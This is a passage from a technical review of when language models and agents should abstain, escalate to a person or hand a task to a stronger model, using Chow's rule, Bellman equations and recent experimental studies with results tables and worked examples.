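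A rate of 91% can't rise much, and a model that gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance would be right to abstain at all these thresholds. So Moon also compared decisions on individual questions. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on t should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, models did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one model did it on 40%.

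Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain these results. In another test, Moon included in the prompt the probability that the model's answer was right, so the model only had to compare it with t. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average response was 0.04. It was 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers, without a question or an answer.

Larger models did better in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence before offering abstention as a fifth option. Confidence predicted abstention much more strongly than other factors did, such as the question's subject. The researchers also altered Gemma's internal activity. Adding a pattern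 associated with high confidence made it abstain less, and adding the reverse pattern made it abstain more, so confidence is a cause of the decision.

The models also abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues told them to use a higher threshold, though they followed it loosely. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The best of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right, so under the rule the model should have answered every question. Kumaran and colleagues may have helped the models by instructing them to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then compare the rating with the threshold. In Moon's main test, the model had to work out these steps itself.

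### Escalating to a person

A company that automates decisions needs to know when its model will hand a case to an employee. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied this with eight models and records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. If a wrong action costs R times as much as escalating, then d = 1/R and the threshold is 1 − 1/R.

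The researchers first measured the threshold each model used when the prompt mentioned no costs. To control the model's chance of being right, they included a hint in the prompt, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the cases. The last column below gives the R that would justify this threshold.

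| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the hint were always right. No penalty for errors could justify that. Neither size nor developer predicts the threshold, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious than its smaller counterpart. If a company switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without checking their thresholds, far fewer cases could reach its staff.

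A single threshold also describes this behavior only roughly. A model that followed Chow's rule would escalate everything below its threshold and nothing above it. The actual escalation rates fell gradually as accuracy rose, and for several models they sometimes went back up.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints to estimate how accurate each model took itself to be. If a model escalated 30% of some group of cases without a hint, and had escalated 30% when the hint was 85% accurate, they recorded 85% as its estimate. The estimate was higher than the true accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). This measure is indirect, because removing the hint may change more than the model's confidence. Averages can also mislead, since GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loans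 to 27 points too high on some comments.

Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
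| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Only the second and fourth rows test whether a model acts on the costs, because the other two gave it no way to work out that the right threshold was 75%. Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason, which is consistent with the model having to convert a cost ratio into a threshold. GPT-5-mini improved even at its lowest reasoning setting, though that setting may still include some reasoning.

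Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by R, and escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model made the right decision in 100% of cases with the original wording, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

Without the hint, the model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell from near-perfect to about 84%. Even that score overstates the model's ability. When an error counts 20 or 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 95% or 98%, so any guess in that range leads to escalation, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the same guesses lead the model to act nearly every time, and it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases. The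 training taught the model to apply Chow's rule to a probability it is given, but not to estimate that probability.

### Paying for help that can only lose points

Estimation errors can't explain the main result of *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Seven open-weight models could answer a four-option question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0, whether the model or the expert gave it. Consulting the expert subtracted a fixed number of points, plus a penalty for waiting. The prompt stated both deductions and the expert's accuracy, so the model should have consulted the expert whenever its own chance of being right was below the expert's accuracy minus the deductions.

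The researchers used 2,291 questions and 54 combinations of accuracy, fee and waiting cost. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert ended with −0.5 points or less even if the expert was right, while a model that gave a wrong answer itself ended with 0. Asking was therefore a mistake at any level of confidence, but the seven models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

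Smaller changes in the terms also had odd effects. Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 points made four of the models ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no costs, should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6. All seven models did ask more often on questions where their confidence was lower, but they largely did not adjust for the expert's accuracy or the cost of help.

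All seven models could read the numbers. In a separate task without quiz questions, they picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But given the two accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, when always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. Given both expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. However, in a test of three models on real questions, adding the expected scores to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points under the original wording.

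You et al. included only models that asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when it was free, so the seven models are not a random sample. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which had helped in the escalation study. A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with fewer questions for each. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time. So the problem is common, but some models largely avoid it.

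### When average accuracy is enough

In another experiment, You and colleagues used an external rule to choose between a model's answer and an expert's, instead of letting the model choose. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, and the expert was Qwen3-32B, which was right 64% of the time. The researchers stored both answers to each question, and the rule compared the model's calibrated confidence with 0.64 minus the penalty for asking. Averaged over 18 sets of penalties, the rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

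A further test used the model's average accuracy on earlier questions in place of its confidence in each answer. This cruder rule makes the same choice for every question at a given cost. For example, a model that is right 45% of the time should always ask when asking costs 0.1 points, because its accuracy is below the threshold of 0.54, and never ask when it costs 0.2. The gain was 0.185 to 0.276 points, at least as large as with confidence scores.

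The models' losses therefore came mainly from ignoring the costs, and one measured number per model, its average accuracy, was enough to correct that. In 7 of the 18 sets of costs, confidence couldn't have mattered, because the threshold was below 0 or above 1. In the other 11, good confidence scores could have helped. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, and asking is worth 0.54 points. The average-accuracy rule always asks and scores 0.54 per question. A rule that used the model's chance of being right on each question would answer the first half and ask about the second, averaging 0.72.

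The models' actual scores gave no such advantage, partly because some hardly varied. Gemma-4-E4B-it's calibrated confidence was 0.516 on every question, so it could not be used to rank them, yet the external rule still gained 0.271 points with it. Another possible reason is that the expert failed on many of the questions that were hard for the models, so sending it those questions gained little.

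In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on how a network's internal state changes from layer to layer. Its score did better than the model's top probability, with a lower area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) in 41 of 45 combinations of model and test. An operator can check whether such a score is worth the extra work by comparing it with the average-accuracy rule on the same questions.

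### Training to abstain or thresholding confidence

Developers can also train a model to abstain, for instance by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and scoring abstentions in between. Comparing such a model with a confidence threshold is hard because a model that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer errors. To account for this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared selective risk at matched coverage. If the trained model answered 70% of the questions, they set the threshold so that the system using it also answered 70%.

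They also separated two ways of lowering the risk: improving the answers and improving the choice of which to withhold. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong, and corrects a net 3 of the other errors. That leaves 13 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 18.6%. A threshold on the original model that withheld 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, would leave 16 errors, or 22.9%. Both systems choose equally well when to abstain, so the difference comes entirely from the 3 corrected answers.

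In the experiments, the strongest abstention-training method was TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its standard form, 0 for abstaining. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question vary in meaning, so TruthRL's lower risk came from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

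Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models only to answer correctly, then applied a threshold to a classifier that reads the model's internal state. The table gives the average selective risk at each abstention-trained model's coverage, with the three versions of TruthRL combined.

| Abstention-training method | Its own risk | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on the accuracy-trained model |
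|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The threshold had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. This is a narrow win, because the comparisons reuse the same nine pairs of model and question set, and the average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The two methods are close in accuracy but differ more in the control they offer.

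TruthRL's three versions gave 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points for abstaining, which should produce thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Coverage varied by less than five points across the versions in eight of the nine settings, although one would expect it to rise considerably as the threshold falls. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, it was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9%. A developer who wanted a more cautious system could not get one by changing the reward, but could set an external threshold to give any coverage.

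### Inside the model or outside it

A designer can train or instruct a model to decide when to abstain, or have separate software decide using the model's answer and a confidence score. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) took the second approach in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which describes a system for checking scientific claims. One part of the system judges whether the evidence supports a claim, and the system reports that verdict only if the confidence score meets a threshold. A user can make the system more cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining.

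With an external threshold, the share of questions answered also can't rise when the stakes rise, as it sometimes did in Moon's study even after training. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training on four thresholds largely fixed this problem. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt still made the model answer 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75.

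The weakness of an external threshold is that it needs labeled answers to similar questions. At t = 0.5, Moon's external rule clearly beat the models' own abstentions when it used recalibrated confidence. But when it was recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another at t = 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining. For OLMo 3, just 200 labeled questions were enough to beat always abstaining at that threshold, but 100 were too few. Using the raw confidence scores led to heavy losses.

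Training a model to decide when to abstain removes the need for a separate calibration step during use. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training one model to adapt to any threshold stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed to make the model's behavior vary with the threshold. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A model can also adjust to stakes that are clear only from the user's words, as when a user asks about a drug dose for a child, while a fixed threshold would miss them.

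For a single question with known costs, the evidence favors having software outside the model compare confidence with the threshold. Software can do this easily, while most of the models tested do it unreliably, and the costs can change without retraining the model. Training is more useful for improving the answers and making confidence more informative. If the model must decide, the escalation study suggests measuring its accuracy on similar cases and giving it that number, along with the costs, after it has committed to an answer. This order prevents the added information from making the answer worse, as the expected scores did in the help-seeking study.

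## Abstaining partway through a task

An agent that works through a task in steps can hand it over at any step. Unlike a classifier with a single image, it can also gather more evidence before it decides. Chow's rule compares the probability that an answer given now is correct with the payoff of abstaining. For an agent, the value of continuing replaces that probability. That value is the expected payoff of going on from the current state and acting well afterward, including the option of handing over later.

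### A check before the decision

Suppose an agent has written a bug fix that has a 0.6 probability of working. Submitting a broken fix incurs a loss of 1, and handing the bug to a programmer incurs a loss of 0.3. Submitting has an expected loss of 0.4, so under Chow's rule the agent hands the bug over at once.

But the agent can also run a test, at a cost of 0.05. Half the time the test passes and the probability rises to 0.9. Otherwise it fails and the probability drops to 0.3. After a pass, the agent should submit, at an expected cost of 0.1. After a failure, it should hand over at a cost of 0.3, because submitting would cost 0.7. The expected cost of testing first is

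0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25,

which is less than the 0.3 for handing over immediately. The one-shot rule stops too early.

The test helps because the agent can respond differently to the two results. It does not make the fix more likely to be correct on average, since the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is still 0.6. If the test could only move the probability to 0.65 or 0.55, the agent would hand over either way and the test would waste 0.05.

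An agent following the one-shot rule can also answer too early. If the handover loss is 0.5, the agent submits the fix at an expected loss of 0.4, although testing first would reduce the expected loss to 0.35. Under Chow's rule, the agent in this example hands over if the handover loss is below 0.4 and submits otherwise. With the test available, it should hand over at once if the handover loss is below 0.2, submit at once if it is above 0.6, and test first in between.

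At the original handover cost, a free test would lower the expected cost from 0.3 to 0.2. This difference of 0.1 is the test's value of information, so the agent should run the test only if it costs no more than that. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. They weigh the expected gain from the answer against the user's effort in giving it, so the designer does not have to tune a confidence threshold for each task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents ask people for the facts that matter. Each task is an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan may be if a fact stays unknown. The benchmark also includes facts that do not change the plan, which a good agent does not ask about.

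### The Bellman equation

The general rule is easier to state in payoffs. Let the payoff be 1 minus the cost, so that a working fix earns 1, a broken one earns 0 and handing over earns 0.7. For a state s, which describes everything the agent has learned so far, let V(s) be the expected payoff if the agent acts as well as possible from there. Then

V(s) = max{ h, W(s) },

where h is the payoff of handing over and W(s) is the value of continuing. W(s) is the value of the best of the agent's other actions. An action a that ends the episode, such as submitting, is worth its expected payoff. An action that leads to a new state s′ is worth

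Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − c(a),

where c(a) is its cost. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow, so each value already includes the agent's later choices. The agent should hand over when W(s) is less than h.

The designer solves the equation by starting with the last decision and working backward. After a passed test, submitting is worth 0.9 and handing over is worth 0.7, so the agent should submit. After a failed test, submitting is worth only 0.3, so the agent should hand over. Testing first is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.75. This is more than the 0.6 for submitting immediately or the 0.7 for handing over immediately, so W is 0.75.

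Chow's rule is the special case where answering is the only alternative to abstaining. W is then the probability that the answer is right, and h is 1 − d.

A handover may also cover only one step. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares the value of following an algorithm's treatment policy at the current step with the value of leaving that step to the clinician, minus a penalty for deferring. Both values allow for later deferrals. Because the effects of treatment are uncertain, the method repeats the comparison in many plausible models of the patient and defers when the clinician's option has the higher value in more than a set share of them.

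### How far ahead to look

Statisticians studied such problems before Chow. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave the classic method, which grew out of quality control. An inspector examines items one at a time, and after each one accepts the batch, rejects it or examines another. The inspector continues as long as the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, stays within a fixed interval. A sorting machine could likewise scan a digit again where Chow's would abstain, if each scan had independent noise. If 7s and 1s are equally common, two scans that are each three times as likely under 7 as under 1 give odds of nine to one in favor of 7, or a probability of 0.9.

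Working backward exactly is often impractical because there are too many possible histories. For example, 20 observations that can each take ten values have 10²⁰. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, therefore examines shortcuts. The simplest compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. If the extra step is better, continuing is right, because at least one plan beats stopping now. If it isn't, a longer plan may still be better than stopping now.

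Suppose the agent must set up a test environment before it can run the test, and setup subtracts 0.02 from the value of the outcome. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares handing over now, worth 0.70, with handing over after setup, worth 0.68 because setup alone teaches it nothing. It therefore hands over now, even though setting up the environment and then running the test is worth 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. The chapter gives a statistical example in which rules that look one or two observations ahead both stop immediately, while a better plan takes one observation and then decides whether to take 40 more.

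Looking one step ahead is optimal if the problem has a last step and is "monotone", meaning that once this shortcut favors stopping, it will favor stopping at every later step, whatever happens. The bug example with the setup cost is not monotone, because the test becomes worth running as soon as the environment is ready.

Another shortcut compares stopping now with never stopping. It too can make an agent stop too early but never continue too long, since continuing must be right if it is better than stopping even without a later chance to stop. In the bug example, an agent that never hands over can earn at most 0.6, so an agent using this shortcut hands over immediately and misses the 0.75.

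### Stopping a language model mid-solution

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply this second shortcut to language models that write out solutions to mathematics problems. The system can stop the model and hand over after any token, which is a word or part of a word. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and handing over earns a fixed r. Their rule, dynamic value thresholding, hands over as soon as the model's chance of success falls below r. This is the probability that the model would be right if it wrote to the end with no further opportunity to stop. A small network estimates this probability from the model's internal state at each token.

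If the system knows this chance exactly, the rule earns on average at least as much as never handing over, always handing over, or deciding once from the problem statement alone. The same guarantee holds against a single decision at a later token only if a solution whose chance falls below r cannot recover by that token.

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The baselines decided whether to abstain either before the model started writing or at a fixed token. Each baseline used the same kind of small network, the model's own assessment of whether it could answer, or additional training to abstain. The table shows the share of accepted answers that were correct on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when each method handed over 90% of them.

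| Method | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No handovers | 16% | 43% |
| Best decision before writing | 34% | 69% |
| Best decision after 100 tokens | 33% | 75% |
| Dynamic value thresholding | 64% | 91% |

Deciding before writing saves the most tokens, and at this handover rate the rule saved 92% to 95% as many. On the easier GSM8K problems, where the models started at 87% and 88%, the rule reached 99%.

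None of these baselines scored a finished solution, so the results show that watching the solution throughout is better than deciding early at a fixed point, but not that stopping midway is more accurate than waiting until the end. The researchers chose each threshold to produce a given share of handovers, so only the order of the estimates mattered. An operator who sets the threshold equal to r needs calibrated estimates, and the network's were somewhat miscalibrated. *CaRT* (2025), which trains agents to stop gathering information at the right time, cites earlier work showing that good stopping depends on accurate estimates of value.

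### When the shortcut is optimal

Davidov and colleagues derive the Bellman condition, in which the value of continuing includes later chances to hand over. This value depends on later decisions, which the rule is supposed to determine, so they replace that value with the value of a model that never hands over.

The replacement can lower the expected reward. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving a problem, handing over earns 0.7, and the next line of the solution will move the chance to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, as in the bug example with a free test. Dynamic value thresholding hands over immediately and earns 0.7. Waiting for the next line, then handing over only if the chance falls to 0.3, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. The paper's formula for this kind of loss, which it calls the "option value of waiting", averages the amount by which the chance of success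 rises above r, counting zero when it stays below. Here it gives 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1.

An appendix gives an argument that the rule satisfies the Bellman condition anyway. But the argument sets the value of everything that could have followed to zero once the agent hands over. In this example that value is 0.8, so the rule does not satisfy the condition.

The paper's optimality theorem requires a model that already writes the best possible solutions. Such a model only chooses continuations that lead to the highest achievable reward, so its chance of success stays constant as it writes. The shortcut therefore loses nothing, because waiting would provide no new information. But such a model would solve every problem that has a correct solution within the length limit, so it would hardly ever need to hand over.

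The theorem does not cover the bug example because the test result is random, so the agent cannot choose whether the test passes. The same applies to an agent that searches a database or asks a person a question. The theorem also does not cover an imperfect language model, even one that only writes text, because the model's next line may be a good idea or a mistake.

This reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so waiting for another token never lowers the expected reward as long as the system can still hand over afterward. The reason to stop early is to save computation, which the reward doesn't include.

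The paper also shows that stopping early may add little reward. If no single token changes the chance of success by more than 0.02, that chance is still at least r − 0.02 when the rule stops a solution midway. Stopping then earns at most 0.02 more than finishing would. A rule that waited for the chance to fall further would gain more each time it stopped, and would let some solutions continue and recover.

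### A threshold that changes over time

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) includes the cost of each step. A small "junior" model works on a task for up to T steps and can hand it to a stronger "senior" model at any step. Each step costs κ, a handover costs γ and a wrong answer costs L. The senior is right with probability q. After each step t, the system updates b, the probability that the junior's finished answer would be right.

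Suppose first that the only alternative to handing over now is to finish alone. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L, and finishing costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. The junior should hand over when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

If steps carry no penalty and the senior is always right, the threshold is 1 − γ/L, which is Chow's threshold with d = γ/L. If the senior is right with probability q, the threshold is q − γ/L, the same as for a classifier with a fallible helper. The last term raises the threshold early in the task, when finishing alone would still take many steps.

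Shaikh calls this rule "myopic" because it ignores the option of continuing for a while and handing over later. The Bellman equation includes that option. In costs, it is

V_t(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)] },

where b′ is the probability after the next step. At the last step, the junior chooses between handing over and answering, so the threshold is q − γ/L. Only there does the best policy reduce to Chow's rule. If steps are free, the junior has no reason to hand over any earlier, because it can always look at more evidence first.

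Shaikh proves that the best policy uses one threshold at each step, assuming that signals from different steps are independent given whether the junior would succeed. A higher b now makes a higher b later more likely, so the expected loss from continuing falls as b rises. The loss from handing over stays the same, so the two losses cross only once.

The best threshold may rise or fall during the task. The penalty for the remaining steps is a reason to hand over early, while the prospect of better evidence is a reason to wait. Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps with L = 1, γ = 0.15 and q = 0.9. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, the best threshold rose slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumped to 0.75 at the last step. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, the best threshold was about 1 for the first 20 steps, fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose to 0.30 by step 39.

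The next table compares policies in the simulation where each step costs less. The total is the expected cost of wrong answers plus the cost of steps and handovers.

| Policy | Accuracy | Steps and handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Hand over now or finish alone | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Junior finishes, then hands over if in doubt | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
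| Tuned constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Best changing threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The rule that ignores later handovers has a higher total cost than letting the junior finish every task and then handing over the doubtful ones. Its threshold at the first step is 0.828, so it hands over 62% of tasks after one step. A constant threshold tuned on the simulation does almost as well as the best schedule, so most of the benefit here comes from waiting for evidence. The combined system is more accurate than the senior, partly because the simulated senior is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, and Shaikh warns against giving that margin any weight.

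Shaikh also proves that, with the finish-alone threshold, errors in b raise the expected cost by at most L times their average size, and concludes from this that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. But the bound covers only the choice between handing over now and finishing alone, so it leaves out the loss from failing to wait. With perfect probabilities, the finish-alone rule has no regret by that measure, although it cost 0.044 more per task than the best schedule.

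Calibration matters too. In another simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the tasks that the junior would fail produce the same signals as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of handovers fell from 47% to 37%, because the junior looked confident on tasks that it should have handed over.

### A small test with code models

Shaikh then tried handovers between two real models, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as the junior and the 7-billion-parameter version as the senior. The models wrote short programs for 257 tasks, and automatic tests checked the results. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. The system estimated b from running averages of three measures of the junior's confidence in its tokens, and handed the task to the senior when b fell below a constant threshold.

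With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the junior's program. It solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated 0.98 times as many tokens as the junior did alone. Letting the junior finish before deciding solved 75.0% but took 1.41 times as many tokens. These ratios count tokens from both models equally. The senior has more than four times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes more compute, and the ratio of 0.98 understates the compute used when handing over.

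This experiment supports stopping hopeless attempts early, but it does not test the changing threshold from the proofs. It covers one pair of models, each run once on one set of tasks. The senior solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, or 56%, so a rule that used the senior's overall accuracy of 81% as q would overestimate the benefit of handing over hard tasks.

The evidence for each decision also improved as the junior wrote. b ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 51% of the time at the start, hardly better than chance, and 76% of the time by the end. An early handover therefore saves tokens but relies on weaker evidence.

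### Do agents buy information sensibly?

An agent can benefit from waiting only if it knows when more evidence is worth the delay. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agents could gather information or commit to an answer, but could not hand the task over. Each piece of information multiplied the final reward by a discount between 0 and 1, so waiting reduced the reward by more when the agent had more to gain.

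In the simplest task, one of three boxes contained a prize of 1. The agent could open a box to check it, which multiplied the reward by γ, or commit to a box. When the prompt gave the probability for each box and the agent could reason before acting, its choices matched the paper's reference policy in 94% of games. Removing the probabilities lowered this to 23%, and removing the reasoning instead lowered it to 20%. The best choice depends on the probabilities, so the 23% does not show poor reasoning.

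Ding and colleagues describe the best policy as committing to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and checking it otherwise. Committing above γ is right, because an agent that checks can never earn more than γ, but checking below γ is not always best when there are three boxes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.55. Committing immediately earns 0.50. Checking the first box finds the prize half the time. Otherwise, the second box's probability rises to 0.6, and committing to it is better than checking again. Checking first therefore earns 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44, so the agent should commit even though 0.5 is below γ.

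In a second task, the agent answered factual questions and could look up documents first. The researchers asked the model for its confidence and recalibrated the number it gave, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. They then put the recalibrated number in the prompt.

| Strategy | Questions with a lookup | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
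| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent with reasoning and recalibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in reward, and the recalibrated confidence added another 0.010. The confidence had a clearer effect on when the agent searched. With it, the agent searched much more often when the penalty for searching was low and less often when the penalty was high. The agent adjusted its searching only slightly to the penalty when it lacked the confidence, and tended to answer whenever it had a plausible candidate.

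The third task was to write code that read a data file whose format the agent could not see. The format had three unknown features, and the filename hinted at each. The agent could test a feature, or run its code to see whether it worked. A predictor trained on filenames guessed each feature correctly about 67% of the time, so if the guesses are independent, all three are right about 30% of the time.

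Whether to guess first depends on how much each test and each run of the code reduces the reward. Suppose each test leaves 80% of the reward, each run leaves 90%, and a guess is right 30% of the time. Testing all three features and then running the code earns 0.8³ × 0.9 = 0.46. Running a guess first, and testing everything only if it fails, earns an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.56. If each test instead leaves 90% and each run only 65%, testing first earns 0.47 and guessing first earns 0.41.

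Without the predictor's probabilities in its prompt, the agent always tested at least one feature before running any code, whatever the penalties for testing and running code. Reinforcement learning raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 but did not change this behavior. With the probabilities in the prompt, even the untrained agent adapted to the penalties, sometimes running code first and testing more when the penalty for running code was high. Training with the probabilities raised the average reward to 0.268. The training examples showed how filenames related to formats, but the agent trained without explicit probabilities did not learn to use that relation when deciding whether to test.

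## Where one-shot theory fails for agents

Chow's proof treats each case separately. This works because each case needs only one decision, errors and abstentions have fixed losses, and no decision affects a later case. None of these conditions holds for an agent that books a trip or repairs a program, because it makes many decisions and each one changes what it can do next.

### Small risks over many steps

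Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has a 1% risk of error, and a single error ruins the task. At d = 0.02 the threshold is 98%, so under Chow's rule the agent takes every step without asking for help. But if the errors are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs an error risk of about 0.1% per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to ask how long a task can be. If each step is right with probability p and the agent never corrects itself, it has a chance s of completing a task of

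H = ln s / ln p

steps. For an even chance of success, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

A designer can control the total risk by dividing it among the steps, just as one divides the allowed chance of failure among cutoffs when testing several. With 50 steps at 0.1% each, the failure rate is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The shares don't have to be equal. If 49 easy steps have a risk of 0.05% each, the remaining step can have a risk of 2.55%. This method is valid, but its strict thresholds cause many abstentions, and certifying a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked steps without an error.

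Agents can do much better than the formula for independent errors predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated online services. In one subtask, the agent has to renew an expired login before it can fetch a reading. Based on the models' success on separate subtasks, the formula predicts that they would complete 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains. They completed 74.4%, excluding two services whose full chains no model completed.

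Part of this gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on. The median successful run made 14 calls, so these chains were not 20 steps that all had to succeed. The other likely reason is that errors cluster, so a model that completes the early subtasks in a service tends to complete the later ones.

### Dependent errors

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin flip to show that the accuracy of each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task requires two steps, and both succeed only if the same flip lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, and so does the task, although multiplying the two chances gives 25%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the task always fails. In both cases, a confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated.

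If each of 50 steps has a 1% risk of error, the chance of completing them all without an error can be anything from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if no two errors ever fall in the same episode, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of episodes. Calibrating the confidence at each step can't narrow this range.

An exact formula does exist:

P(success) = Π_t P(step t succeeds | all earlier steps succeeded).

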